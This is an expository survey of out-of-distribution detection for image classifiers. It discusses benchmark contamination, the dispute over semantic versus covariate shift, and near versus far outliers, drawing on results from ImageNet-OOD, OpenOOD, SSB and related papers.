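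The first row shows that outlier sets cleaned by hand can still contain known classes. Trained annotators had declared these 474 images free of them, but a closer look found a known class in 197. Volkov and colleagues report that 3.8% of validation images, or about 1,900, contain no known object. The 655 certified outliers make up 1.3%, and adding all the ambiguous images would raise that to only 3.3%. The two papers disagree even though they come from the same research group in Prague.

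#### Results

No ordinary classifier did well on the test. DINOv3-7B, a very large network pretrained without labels, had the lowest FPR95, 64.4%, when combined with a version of the relative Mahalanobis detector that first scales all feature vectors to the same length. Rozumnyi and colleagues tested 30 classifiers. Those trained only on ImageNet-1K averaged an FPR95 of 79.0% with their best detector, and those pretrained on ImageNet-21K averaged 73.7%.

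The abstract gives 51% as the limit that no combination beat, and this figure comes from a vision-language model. Such a model turns images and pieces of text into vectors that it can compare, and it classifies an image by finding the class name with the most similar vector. A detector called NegLabel adds names of things outside the known classes. Let $u_k$ be the similarity of the image to the $k$-th known name and $v_m$ its similarity to the $m$-th added name. The score is

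$$s(x) = \frac{\sum_k e^{u_k/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{u_k/\tau} + \sum_m e^{v_m/\tau}}$$

with $\tau = 0.01$, and a low score indicates an outlier. The result depends heavily on which names are added. One list held 5,000 WordNet entries chosen to be unlike the known classes. For another, GPT-5.4 wrote 20 names per known class that people could easily confuse with it. The table shows the FPR95 for three of the eight models.

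| Model | Best score without added names | WordNet | GPT-5.4 | Both lists | The 522 true names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-B/16 | 87.0% | 80.2% | 73.4% | 71.7% | 33.6% |
| OpenCLIP-H/14 | 72.5% | 71.1% | 53.6% | 54.4% | 8.7% |
| SigLIP2-g | 71.8% | 68.9% | 51.3% | 51.2% | 6.0% |
| Mean of all eight | 77.8% | 74.6% | 58.6% | 58.8% | 13.8% |

The 51% result comes from SigLIP2-g with both lists, and GPT-5.4's list alone is almost as good. That list may have had two advantages. Rozumnyi and colleagues chose the length of both lists based on results on these same outliers. GPT-5.4 also supplied descriptions to the annotators, who certified an image only if they could name the object, so the outliers may lean towards objects that GPT-5.4 can name.

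The method in the last column is not a usable detector, because it requires knowing the outliers in advance. Rozumnyi and colleagues conclude from its results that the models already represent the images well enough and only need a better list of names. That is probably too hopeful, because a list drawn up without seeing the outliers needs far more than 522 names, and some of them will also resemble ID images. When they gave the models all the names produced by ten runs of GPT-5.4, about 74 per class, the average FPR95 rose slightly, to 60.9%.

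#### Limits of the set

The test's 655 images are too few to determine which of two good detectors is better, but enough to show that these outliers are harder than NINCO's. With its best detector, EVA02-L reached 16.9% on NINCO and 65.0% here.

Each image in the set turned up in a web search for a known class, and a person then mistakenly confirmed that it showed that class. An FPR95 of 65% on these images is therefore a fair estimate for near misses, such as an unlisted species that resembles a listed one, but not for the outliers that a deployed classifier usually receives.

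Some of the errors may also come from the training labels. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) points out that the same procedure produced the training and validation sets. If 1.3% of the training images also show none of the classes, roughly 16,000 training photographs have a wrong label. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) describes one check in which only about 90% of the training labels agreed with a model's predictions. A classifier trained on black-footed cats labelled "lynx" has learned to accept them, and no post-hoc detector can be expected to undo that. Retraining a classifier without the mislabelled images would show how much of the 65% they explain.

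## The dispute over semantic and covariate shift

A classifier that tells dogs from cats might label a blurred photograph of a dog "dog", a pencil sketch of a dog "cat" and a sharp photograph of a fox "dog". Researchers agree that an OOD detector should flag the fox, but they disagree about the blurred photograph and the sketch.

The blur and the sketch are covariate shifts, and the fox is a semantic shift. *ImageNet-OOD* (Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, 2023) defines covariate shift as a change in the distribution of images, $P(x)$, that leaves the probability of each label given the image, $P(y \mid x)$, the same. It defines semantic shift as a change in which the test images belong to classes that do not occur in training.

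| What the detector should find | Blurred dog, labelled "dog" | Sketch of a dog, labelled "cat" | Fox, labelled "dog" |
|---|---|---|---|
| New classes | Accept | Accept | Flag |
| Wrong labels | Accept | Flag | Flag |
| Any change from the training images | Flag | Flag | Flag |

A detector that flags the sketch raises a false alarm under the first row but catches a mistake under the second. This disagreement does not arise in standard benchmarks because their ID test images come from the same source as the training images and include few sketches or badly blurred pictures.

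In the last row, "out of distribution" has its literal meaning. Zhang and colleagues give a similar formal definition, under which a distribution is OOD if nearly all of its probability lies in a region where the training distribution has practically none. Sketches of dogs meet that definition if every training image is a photograph. But in the same paper they count shifted images of known classes as ID, so in practice they follow the first row.

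### The case for counting only new classes

Ahmed and Courville (2019), in *Detecting semantic anomalies*, called the existing benchmarks "ill-motivated". They argue that a classifier should keep working when a new camera or stronger image compression changes the pictures, so an alarm would be unhelpful. An alarm is useful when a new kind of object appears, because the classifier cannot label it correctly. A test that pairs two datasets mixes both kinds of change, so a detector can do well by responding to the kind that users want it to ignore.

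They add that what counts as semantic, and therefore whether an image is an outlier, depends on the classifier's task. A bed in the middle of a kitchen is an anomaly for a scene classifier but an ordinary bed for an object classifier. An object classifier that became less certain because of the kitchen would be relying on the background.

To show how easy the old tests are, Ahmed and Courville fitted a mixture of three Gaussians to the pixel values of each colour channel in CIFAR-10 and flagged images with unlikely pixels. This detector uses no information about shapes or objects. Its AUPR, computed as average precision, was 99.0% on the shrunken Tiny ImageNet images and 99.8% on the shrunken LSUN images. Those files contain the resizing noise, but the detector also reached 96.8% on Tiny ImageNet patches, which had not been shrunk. It did badly only on the LSUN patches, at 58.1%.

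In their replacement test, they remove one class from a dataset, train the classifier on the rest and measure how well the detector finds the missing class among the test images. The known and unknown images therefore come from the same dataset. They repeat this for every class and average the results. The pixel detector's average precision fell to 11.2% on CIFAR-10, where a random detector gets 10%.

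Besides CIFAR-10 and STL-10, another set of photographs in ten classes, they used five groups of similar classes from ImageNet. They also trained classifiers with rotation prediction as a second task, in the hope that this would make the network learn more about the shapes of objects. These are the average precisions:

| Dataset | Random detector | MSP | ODIN | MSP, with rotation task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
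| CIFAR-10 | 10.0% | 34.9% | 36.6% | 40.2% |
| STL-10 | 10.0% | 21.1% | 22.3% | 24.4% |
| 12 hounds | 8.3% | 23.9% | 25.9% | 24.7% |
| 10 cars | 10.0% | 21.5% | 22.5% | 21.7% |
| 9 snakes | 11.1% | 18.6% | 19.2% | 20.2% |
| 6 spiders | 16.7% | 21.2% | 24.2% | 22.9% |
| 6 fungi | 16.7% | 42.6% | 44.6% | 44.2% |

The scores are low because a missing class usually resembles some of the remaining ones. On CIFAR-10, MSP scored lowest, at 14.1%, when automobiles were missing, probably because the classifier had still been trained on trucks.

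The rotation task also raised classification accuracy on CIFAR-10, from 96.0% to 96.8%. To test whether detection improves whenever accuracy does, Ahmed and Courville trained another classifier on images with a random square near the centre masked out. Its accuracy rose to 96.3%, but its average precision fell slightly, to 34.4%. The fall is smaller than the variation between training runs, so the result shows only that a small gain in accuracy need not improve detection.

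Some unrelated cues remain in the held-out-class test. Ahmed and Courville point out that photos of ringneck snakes usually show them in somebody's hand, and photos of race cars usually show them on a race track. A detector could flag an image because of the hand rather than the snake. Partly for this reason, they recommend holding out each class in turn, since a single fixed split might happen to favour detectors that use such cues.

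A larger gap is that the test contains no blurred dogs. Half of the argument is that a good detector should ignore changes of camera and style, but a test without such changes cannot measure whether a detector ignores them.

### Adding shifted images to the known side

Full-spectrum detection, which Jingkang Yang and others proposed in 2022, fills that gap. It keeps the same outliers but adds images of known classes under covariate shift to the ID side of the test. In OpenOOD v1.5, Zhang and colleagues took these images from three datasets to test an ImageNet-1K classifier. ImageNet-C, from which they drew 10,000 images, contains photographs with 15 kinds of corruption, such as blur and noise, at five levels of severity. ImageNet-R contains drawings, sculptures and other renditions of 200 of the classes. ImageNet-V2 contains new images collected in the same way as the original test images,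 so it differs from them only slightly.

The AUROC on near-OOD images fell by more than ten points for most detectors. The table gives four examples with a ResNet-50. GradNorm computes its score from gradients, and SHE compares an image's features with stored patterns for each class.

| Detector | Standard test | Full-spectrum test | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 76.0% | 60.8% | −15.2 |
| SHE | 73.8% | 61.2% | −12.6 |
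| GradNorm | 73.0% | 62.7% | −10.3 |
| MOS | 72.9% | 66.2% | −6.7 |

MOS, which sorts the classes into groups, had the smallest drop. It ranks last of these four on the standard test but first on the full-spectrum test, so including shifted images can reverse a ranking.

The new AUROC hides how badly the detectors treat the shifted images, because it averages over them and the ordinary ones. ImageNet-R has 30,000 images and ImageNet-V2 has 10,000, so the additions come to 50,000, next to 45,000 ordinary photographs. If $A$ is the AUROC for the shifted images alone, then for MSP

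$$0.474 \times 76.0\% + 0.526 \times A = 60.8\%$$

which gives an $A$ of about 47%. MSP therefore rates a shifted image of a known class as more abnormal than a real outlier slightly more often than not.

Zhang and colleagues give two reasons for treating this as a fault. First, a person asked to sort dogs from cars would not call a blurred dog something new. Second, a system normally withholds its answer when the detector flags an image, so a detector that flags shifted images cancels the benefit of a classifier that can handle them. Training on altered images helps somewhat. AugMix, which mixes several distortions of each training image, raised the AUROC of SHE from 61.2% to 69.7%, the best full-spectrum result on near-OOD images in the paper.

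But the same experiments provide a good argument against the full-spectrum goal. The ResNet-50 labels 76.2% of the ordinary ID images correctly, but only 54.4% of the combined ID set. A perfect full-spectrum detector would accept every image in that set, and the classifier would mislabel about 46% of them. MSP's 47% is therefore less clearly a failure, since the classifier probably mislabeled many of the shifted images that MSP flagged.

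### The case for counting the classifier's errors

The alternative is for the detector to flag any image the classifier mislabels, whatever the cause. According to Yang and colleagues, several papers from 2022 and 2023 argue for this, including Averly and Chao's *Unified Out Of Distribution Detection* and Guérin and colleagues' *Out-of-distribution detection is not all you need*. An image then counts as ID if the classifier labels it correctly and as OOD if not. An image of a new class always counts as OOD, because every available label is wrong.

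Under this definition, which images the detector should flag depends on the classifier. If a better network labels the sketch "dog", the detector should now accept the sketch instead of flagging it. Two classifiers tested on the same pictures therefore have different sets of outliers, and their AUROCs measure different things.

*A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, by Jaeger and colleagues, is the main benchmark for this view. It uses a metric that takes account of the classifier's accuracy, the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC). Coverage is the share of images that the system accepts, and risk is the share of wrong labels among the accepted images. Sort $n$ images from most to least confident, and let $e_i$ be 1 if the label of the $i$-th image is wrong and 0 if it is right. Then

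$$\text{AURC} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} e_i$$

A lower AURC is better. Suppose the classifier ranks five images by top probability, from highest to lowest: a sharp dog, the blurred dog, the fox, a sharp cat, the sketch. It mislabels the fox and the sketch. As the system accepts the images in that order, the risk is 0, 0, 1/3, 1/4 and 2/5, and the AURC is the mean of these values, 19.7%. A perfect order would put the two errors last and give 13%.

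If we now replace the classifier with one that labels the sketch correctly but leaves the order unchanged, the AURC improves to 15.7%, but the AUROC for separating right from wrong labels falls from 83% to 50%. It was 83% because five of the six pairs of a right and a wrong label were in the correct order. Now only the fox is wrong, and two of the four right labels rank above it. The user is better off with the second classifier, and only AURC reflects that. However, an improvement in AURC may come entirely from the classifier, so it is little evidence of a better detector unless the classifier stays fixed.

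AURC also depends heavily on the most confident errors. When 10,000 images are ranked by confidence, an error at the top adds about 14 times as much to AURC as one in the middle. A later variant, AUGRC, divides the number of accepted errors by the number of test images instead of the number accepted, which reduces that ratio to two. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier report both metrics.

The newer detectors lose their advantage on failure detection. Yang and colleagues report that four papers, including one by Jaeger and colleagues, all found that no modern detector did better than MSP. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier likewise found in their comparison that MSP and similar scores were best at detecting a classifier's errors on known classes.

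### ImageNet-OOD

The newer detectors had beaten MSP on many benchmarks for new classes, so Yang and colleagues asked what these detectors were detecting. To test this, they needed outliers that differed from ImageNet-1K in content but in little else. They took images from ImageNet-21K, because both sets were collected in the same way, and removed the ambiguous classes step by step.

1. They removed the 1,000 known classes and every class that is broader or narrower than one of them in WordNet.
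2. They removed everything under "organism", because WordNet mixes biological ranks with everyday terms. For example, it does not connect "herbivore" with "cattle", although pictures of herbivores show cattle.
3. They removed classes that the classifier might reasonably treat as relatives of a known class. A network trained on dogs and vehicles may have learned to tell animals from vehicles, and it is then unclear whether a cat is a new class or an unusual example of an old one.
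4. They spent 20 hours choosing 637 classes from the rest by hand, leaving out pairs that look alike, such as viola and violin, and another six hours checking the images.

The second step leaves ImageNet-OOD with no animals or plants, so researchers cannot use it to test how a detector would treat the fox or an unlisted species in a nature survey. Detecting unlisted species in such surveys is one of the main uses that Ahmed and Courville had in mind.

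Yang and colleagues tested nine scores on 13 convolutional networks. The table gives the average AUROC in four tests. In the first two, the detector must distinguish ordinary ImageNet-1K images from images of new classes. The outlier set in the first test, OpenImage-O, comes from a different collection. The third test replaces the ImageNet-1K images with ImageNet-R, so the detector must tell a drawing of a known object from a photograph of a new one. The fourth uses the same images as the second, but the detector must find those the classifier labels wrongly. Max-Cosine uses the angle between an image's features and each class's weights.

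| Score | OpenImage-O | ImageNet-OOD | ImageNet-OOD against ImageNet-R | ImageNet-OOD, wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 84.6% | 79.8% | 48.0% | 86.9% |
| Maximum logit | 87.9% | 80.5% | 40.4% | 84.1% |
| Energy | 87.6% | 79.9% | 38.9% | 83.1% |
| Max-Cosine | 85.8% | 80.7% | 36.3% | 84.8% |
| ViM | 88.9% | 79.8% | 35.9% | 82.5% |
| ASH | 90.1% | 79.5% | 46.2% | 81.0% |
| ReAct | 82.7% | 63.4% | 35.0% | 65.7% |
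| Nearest neighbour | 76.0% | 59.3% | 36.9% | 55.0% |
| Mahalanobis | 76.0% | 64.8% | 37.8% | 65.9% |

On OpenImage-O, ASH leads MSP by 5.5 points and ViM leads it by 4.3. On ImageNet-OOD, ASH is slightly behind MSP, ViM is level with it, and the best method, Max-Cosine, leads it by only 0.9 points. This suggests that the gains on OpenImage-O came largely from covariate shift, but doesn't prove it, because the two datasets also differ in their classes and OpenImage-O contains some images of known classes.

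Three further experiments address covariate shift more directly. In the first, Yang and colleagues divided ImageNet-R and ImageNet-OOD into 100 groups each by the images' distance from the closest ImageNet-1K image, measured with a network trained without labels on other photographs. Energy, ViM and ReAct flagged drawings of known objects more readily than photographs of new objects at the same distance, and the difference was statistically significant.

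They also zoomed in on a single photograph of an ostrich. After the zoom, the classifier still recognised it with 98% probability, and MSP still rated it more normal than 95.3% of ImageNet-OOD. ViM and ReAct had both rated it more normal than 99% of those images before the zoom, but only about 61% afterwards. One image is weak evidence, but it helps illustrate the average results.

The third experiment used networks with random weights, which have not learned any classes. Nothing is in-distribution for such a network, so every detector should have an AUROC near 50%. Yet the detectors flagged blurred images as outliers and rated noisy ones as more normal than ordinary photographs. On ImageNet-OOD, their AUROC stayed close to 50%, which is good evidence that the dataset contains few of the low-level cues that an untrained network responds to.

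In the last column of the table, the maximum logit beats MSP by 0.7 points at finding new classes but loses by 2.8 points at finding wrong labels, although both tests use the same images and count the new classes as OOD. The difference comes from the ID images that the classifier gets wrong. The maximum logit gives them more normal scores than MSP does, while both scores rank the new classes almost identically. Accepting a misclassified dog is correct when the target is new classes but a mistake when the target is wrong labels.

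Yang and colleagues therefore conclude that the maximum logit improves on MSP by accepting more wrong labels. This is a serious fault if the user relies on the labels, but not if the user is collecting pictures of new kinds of object and does not want to sort through terriers that the classifier mistook for another breed. Yang and colleagues also note that in many papers, researchers say they want to prevent failures but measure only how well a detector finds new classes.

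### The objection to using classifiers at all

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, reject the whole approach. They argue that detection should determine whether an image comes from a different distribution. Scores based on logits instead measure whether the classifier is unsure which known label to choose, and scores based on features indicate whether the image's features lie far from those of the training images. A classifier learns only what it needs to separate its own classes, so an outlier can have features like those of the training images and receive a confident label.

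In their simplest example, a network trained on the airplanes, cats and trucks of CIFAR-10 reached 95% accuracy. It could separate those classes without learning what distinguishes a cat from a dog. When they added dogs as outliers, the dogs' features overlapped almost completely with the cats', and the Mahalanobis detector had an AUROC of 53.7%.

The next experiment measures how much of the error comes from the features. Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier, which they call an oracle, to separate the features of ImageNet-1K images from those of known outliers, then tested it on other images from the same two sets. Real detectors never see the outliers beforehand, so they treat the oracle's remaining error as unavoidable for any feature-based detector. This error was still above 5% on ImageNet-OOD for their largest network, a DINOv2 model pretrained on a large set of web images.

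Their word for this error, "irreducible", is too strong. A linear oracle can only find a flat boundary, and a curved one might still separate the outliers it misses. The Mahalanobis distance itself produces curved boundaries. The result can also be read more hopefully, because an oracle AUROC near 95% shows that a large network's features contain most of the information a detector would need.

Knowing which part of the features to use is the harder problem. Li and colleagues reduced the features to between 32 and 256 directions, choosing the number that worked best for each outlier set, and the AUROC of the Mahalanobis detector rose by more than ten points on average. But directions chosen for ImageNet-OOD made the same detector worse on Textures and iNaturalist. Someone who does not know what the outliers will look like cannot choose directions this way.

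To argue against the logit scores, they use ImageNet photographs that show objects from several known classes. The classifier is rightly unsure which label to give, and the scores separate these images from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 60%. They also report that the logit scores do no better than chance on the "striped" class of Textures. That example is weaker because some of the striped images show zebras, a known class, as Bitterwolf and colleagues found.

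#### Would a model of the images do better?

One obvious remedy is to model the distribution of the training images directly, but Li and colleagues reject that too. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an image $x$ is an outlier depend on the ratio

$$\frac{p(x \mid \text{OOD})}{p(x \mid \text{ID})}$$

and a model of the training images supplies only the denominator. They illustrate this with ID data from a bell curve around 0 and outliers from one around 2, both with variance 1. The best model of the ID data has its centre at 0. It rates points as abnormal by their distance from 0, which works out to an AUROC of 85.5%. A terrible model with its centre far to the left simply rates larger numbers as more abnormal, and its AUROC is 92.1%. So a worse model of the data can be a better detector.

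This is correct, but the bad model scores higher only because the outliers happen to lie on the right. If they lay around −2, the bad model's AUROC would be 7.9%, while the accurate model's would still be 85.5%. Anyone who does not know where the outliers will be has good reason to prefer the accurate model.

The same ratio is a problem for the methods Li and colleagues recommend, which estimate the probability that an image comes from a different distribution. These methods have to assume something about $p(x \mid \text{OOD})$, yet Li and colleagues themselves point out that in applications such as driving the outliers are different each time. Every detector makes such an assumption, including the ones they criticise, so it is more useful to ask how often the assumption holds in a given application.

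#### Uncertainty about the classifier itself

Some methods try to measure the uncertainty in a classifier's parameters, for instance by training several networks and checking whether their predictions differ. Li and colleagues object that this uncertainty shrinks as the training set grows, even though outliers remain. They trained the last layer of a network on images of airplanes, dogs and trucks and estimated the uncertainty in its weights. With more training images, the detector got worse, and its performance approached that of a detector using a single fixed set of weights.

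The objection is convincing for a layer with a fixed number of weights, but not for certain more flexible models, which stay uncertain in regions where they have no data, however much they have elsewhere.

#### Detection against robustness

Li and colleagues also argue that detecting covariate shift works against making classifiers robust to it. Designers build networks whose output changes little when an object moves or the lighting varies. If they succeed, these shifts cannot be detected from the output. Their evidence is a CIFAR-10 classifier trained to give uniform probabilities on auxiliary outliers. It became better at detecting most new classes, but its accuracy on known classes under covariate shift fell by more than 10%, a drop that testing only on new classes would have missed.

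### Which disagreements an experiment could settle

Whether a detector should flag the sketch that the classifier classified as a cat depends on what happens next, so no experiment can settle it. If flagged images go to a biologist looking for new species, flagging the sketch wastes the biologist's time. If a machine acts on the label, accepting the sketch may do harm. Experiments also can't settle whether to flag the cat shown to a classifier of dogs and vehicles, because only the person who chose the classes knows whether "dog" was meant to stand for animals in general.

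Much of the 2025 critique also depends on this choice. Li and colleagues count it as an error when a score flags an ID image because the classifier is unsure of its label. But if the goal is to find wrong labels, the score should measure that uncertainty, as MSP does.

Other questions can be tested. One is whether a network's features contain enough information to separate new classes. Repeating the oracle experiment with a curved boundary would give a better estimate of the limit. Another is whether the gains on OpenImage-O came from covariate shift. Collecting the classes of ImageNet-OOD again from the source of OpenImage-O would test this by showing whether ASH and ViM again outperform MSP. The finding that detectors respond more to style than to content comes from convolutional networks trained on ImageNet-1K, so it also needs repeating on vision transformers with more pretraining.

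Testers can run a test before choosing a definition if they sort the images into five groups: ordinary ID images that the classifier labels correctly, ordinary ID images that it labels incorrectly, the same two groups for shifted images, and images of new classes. The AUROC for any of the goals is a weighted average of the AUROCs between pairs of these groups. If a paper published the pairwise AUROCs and the size of each group, readers who disagree about the sketch could calculate the result they care about.

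## Near and far outliers

Some new classes are harder to tell from the known ones than others. For a classifier of cats and dogs, a fox is a near outlier and a house number is a far one. Winkens, Bunel and colleagues (2020), in *Contrastive Training for Improved Out-of-Distribution Detection*, argue that near outliers are more common in practice. A medical system will often receive scans from patients with unusual combinations of diseases, but rarely images from a completely broken sensor. Researchers disagree on the boundary between near and far, and they use at least three kinds of definition.

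### Similarity in meaning

Most papers separate near from far outliers by what the classes mean. *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan, 2021) counts SVHN digits as far outliers for a CIFAR-100 classifier and CIFAR-10 images as near ones, because both CIFAR datasets contain similar animals and vehicles. Zhang and colleagues sort the outlier sets for CIFAR classifiers in the same way.

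The labels "near" and "far" are coarse because they apply to whole datasets. With CIFAR-10 as the known data, the CIFAR-100 outliers include leopards, buses and pickup trucks, which resemble known classes, but also oranges and oak trees, which don't.

*Near OOD Detection for Vision-Language Prompt Learning with Contrastive Logit Score* (2024) uses a different rule, in which near outliers are unseen classes from the same image domain as the training set and far outliers come from a different domain. By this rule, oranges from CIFAR-100 are near outliers for CIFAR-10, since both datasets come from one collection, while a pencil sketch of a fox is a far outlier for a classifier trained on photographs of dogs. The two rules often agree on public datasets, because outliers with a very different meaning usually also come from a different source.

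### Confusion log probability

Winkens and colleagues proposed computing the similarity instead. They train several classifiers on the known and outlier datasets together, with the classes of both as possible labels. Then they take held-out outlier images and measure how much probability the classifiers assign to the known classes. Let $C$ be the set of known classes, $D$ the set of held-out outlier images, and $p_j(k \mid x)$ the probability that the $j$-th of $N$ classifiers gives class $k$. The confusion log probability (CLP) is

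$$\text{CLP} = \log\left(\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\;\sum_{k \in C}\;\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} p_j(k \mid x)\right)$$

A high CLP means that the outliers are near the known classes. With natural logarithms, outliers given a 45% probability of belonging to the known classes have a CLP of −0.8, and those given 1% have a CLP of −4.6. Winkens and colleagues averaged the probabilities from five independently trained ResNet-34 networks, because the average is more reliable than the output of one network.

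Winkens and colleagues computed the CLP separately for each outlier class. The table gives the lowest and highest values for each of three dataset pairs, followed by the AUROC of four detectors. The Gram detector uses correlations between features from several layers. The last column shows Winkens and colleagues' own method, which adds a contrastive loss to training. The Mahalanobis results come from a version tuned on labelled outliers.

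| Known classes | Outliers | CLP by class | MSP | Mahalanobis | Gram | Contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | −4.5 to −2.6 | 77.1% | 77.5% | 67.9% | 78.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | −7.4 to −0.8 | 86.4% | 88.2% | 79.0% | 92.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | −12.1 to −7.6 | 89.9% | 99.1% | 99.5% | 99.5% |

Confusion log probability (CLP) changes when CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 swap roles. Every CIFAR-10 class is fairly close to the classes of CIFAR-100, but when CIFAR-10 is the known dataset, the CIFAR-100 classes range from very close to quite distant. Winkens and colleagues therefore describe CIFAR-100 as a mixture of near and far outliers for CIFAR-10, whereas OpenOOD v1.5 classifies it as near.

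The Gram detector ties for first place on SVHN, almost ten points ahead of MSP, but comes last on both CIFAR pairs, more than seven points behind MSP. Testing only on SVHN would have led to recommending Gram over MSP.

Computing CLP requires labelled outliers and training several networks, so it is a tool for people who build benchmarks. It also measures how well a classifier can separate the outliers after training on examples of them, whereas a detector normally can't train on such examples. Outliers with a low CLP may still be hard to detect if the original classifier never needed the features that set them apart.

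### Sorting outlier sets by detector performance

For ImageNet-1K, Zhang and colleagues defined near outliers by how poorly detectors perform on them. They argue that with 1,000 diverse known classes, deciding from the labels which outliers are near is hard or even ambiguous. Their near group consists of SSB-hard and the hand-checked NINCO, and their far group consists of iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O.

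Because detectors' results decided which sets count as near, it is circular to present as a finding that near outliers are harder to detect, but not to ask how large the gap is or whether a new detector narrows it. The classes in SSB-hard were also chosen by meaning, without consulting any detector, so the grouping has some independent support.

The division between near and far sets also holds after wrongly labeled images are removed. SSB-hard contains many images of known classes, which might explain why detectors do badly on it. But in tests by Rozumnyi and colleagues with EVA02-L, the lowest FPR95 was 24.0% on the cleaned SSB-hard sample and 16.9% on NINCO, compared with less than 10% on every cleaned sample from the far group.

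Outliers that are closer in meaning to the training classes are not always harder to detect. Zhang and colleagues grouped the outlier sets for a CIFAR-100 classifier by meaning, and MSP has an average AUROC of 80.3% on the near sets and 77.8% on the far ones. Energy and at least five other post-hoc detectors also do worse on the far sets. So "near" in an OpenOOD table refers to similar objects for classifiers trained on CIFAR and to images that are hard to detect as outliers for those trained on ImageNet.

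### Building a hard outlier set

Researchers in open-set recognition get hard outliers by splitting the classes of one dataset. On Tiny ImageNet, for example, they train on 20 classes and hold out the other 180 as outliers. They average the results over five different splits.

With so few known classes, it is unclear what a classifier should have learned to treat as new. In *Open-Set Recognition*, Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021) describe a related test in which a network trains on four CIFAR-10 classes, such as airplane, automobile, ship and truck, and must then flag bicycles, bees, porcupines and babies from CIFAR-100. The network could do this by responding to low-level differences.

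Their replacement, the Semantic Shift Benchmark (SSB), chooses the unknown classes by how much they resemble the known ones. Part of it covers narrow subjects such as birds, for which Vaze and colleagues use a dataset in which every photograph has labels for 312 attributes, such as a hooked bill or a yellow breast. They compute how often each attribute occurs in each species, train on 100 species and sort the other 100 into easy, medium and hard groups by how closely their attributes match those of a known species. Training on 100 bird species at least gives the classifier a chance to learn which differences separate one species from another.

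The ImageNet part uses the WordNet tree. The distance $d(u,k)$ between an unknown class $u$ and a known class $k$ is the length of the path between them in the tree, and the total for $u$ is

$$D(u) = \sum_{k=1}^{1000} d(u, k)$$

Vaze and colleagues sorted the candidate classes by this total and selected 1,000 easy and 1,000 hard ones, with 50,000 images in each set. The version of SSB-hard in OpenOOD v1.5 has 49,000 images from 980 classes.

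The total is a rough guide to difficulty because it adds up the distances to all the known classes. Suppose one unknown class is two steps from one known class and 14 steps from the other 999, and another unknown class is ten steps from all 1,000. The totals are 13,988 and 10,000, so the second class counts as harder even though it isn't close to any known class.

An older measure, openness, depends only on the numbers of known and unknown classes. Vaze and colleagues found that increasing the number of randomly chosen unknown ImageNet classes from 1,000 to 10,000 lowered AUROC by only about 0.6 points, while moving from the easy to the hard classes lowered it by five to six points.

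Even that may be too small a difference, because the easy set contains more images of known classes than the hard one. In the tests with EVA02-L, the best FPR95 on the two sets differed by only three points before cleaning but by almost 17 afterwards, so contamination had hidden most of the difference between near and far outliers.

### The gap on ImageNet-1K

With a ResNet-50, ASH has the highest average AUROC of the post-hoc detectors on both the near sets (78.17%) and the far sets (95.74%). MSP averages 76.02% and 85.23% on the same sets. Replacing MSP with ASH therefore reduces the number of wrongly ordered pairs of in-distribution and outlier images by about 70% on the far sets but only 9% on the near sets.

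Other detectors show the same slow progress on near outliers. Of the 18 post-hoc detectors that Zhang and colleagues compare with MSP on ImageNet-1K, 14 beat it on the far sets and only six on the near sets. ViM scores more than seven points above MSP on the far sets but four points below it on the near sets. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this is partly because earlier researchers mostly designed and tested their methods on far outliers. The best near result, an AUROC of 82.16%, came from changing both the score and the training, by using ASH on a model trained with AugMix. MSP reached only 77.49% on the near sets with the same training.

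The gap of nearly 18 points for ASH reflects more than closeness in meaning, partly because the outlier sets also contain objects from known classes. Judging by the shares of known classes in Bitterwolf and colleagues' samples, a detector that recognised every known object and ranked all the real outliers correctly would average about 90% on the near sets and 94% to 95% on the far sets.

The source of the images probably matters more. In OpenOOD v1.5, the maximum logit scored 76.5% on the near sets and 89.6% on the far ones, a gap of 13 points. In Vaze and colleagues' test, which also used a ResNet-50, it scored 72.8% on the hard classes and 78.7% on the easy ones, a gap of six points. Both of their sets come from the ImageNet collection, so a detector can't use a difference in source to identify outliers in either. Contamination of the easy set also narrows their gap, so the comparison is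 only suggestive.

Some near outliers may be ambiguous even to people. When Fort and colleagues wrote their paper, the best published AUROC for a CIFAR-100 classifier was about 85% with CIFAR-10 images as outliers and close to 99% with SVHN images. They tried to separate CIFAR-100 from CIFAR-10 themselves, by looking at random images from both datasets and picking out those that belonged to a CIFAR-10 class. They estimated their own AUROC at 96%, although they only had to remember ten classes instead of 100. The test was informal, and they don't claim that people can do no better.

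### Does classification accuracy predict detection?

Vaze and colleagues found that classifiers with higher accuracy on the known classes also recognise unknown ones better. They trained a small network on the usual open-set splits with MSP and two versions of ARPL, which learns a point for each class representing what does not belong to it. The correlation between accuracy and AUROC was 0.95.

That figure pools several datasets, and digits are easier than Tiny ImageNet for both tasks, so part of the correlation reflects differences in difficulty between datasets. In a fairer test that compared different architectures all trained on ImageNet-1K, the correlation was 0.88 for the hard SSB classes and 0.63 for the easy ones. Among ResNets of different sizes, it was at least 0.99 for both.

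Vaze and colleagues then improved the classifier by training for longer, varying the training images more and using label smoothing, which sets the target for the correct class slightly below 100%. The AUROC of MSP rose from a previously published 57.7% to 82.7% on Tiny ImageNet, and from 67.7% to 90.1% on CIFAR-10. With the maximum logit, the improved classifier was on average 0.7 points better than the best published methods over six benchmarks. The stronger version of ARPL, given the same improved training, averaged within 0.03 points of the maximum logit.

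Given these results, when a paper introduces a detector together with a new training recipe, the recipe alone may explain the gain. Vaze and colleagues note that many papers do not report accuracy, so readers cannot check whether it does.

Their theoretical explanation is weaker. They argue that a more accurate classifier tends to have better calibrated probabilities, meaning that the labels it gives 80% probability are right about 80% of the time. But calibration on known classes does not determine what probabilities a classifier gives to images of new classes.

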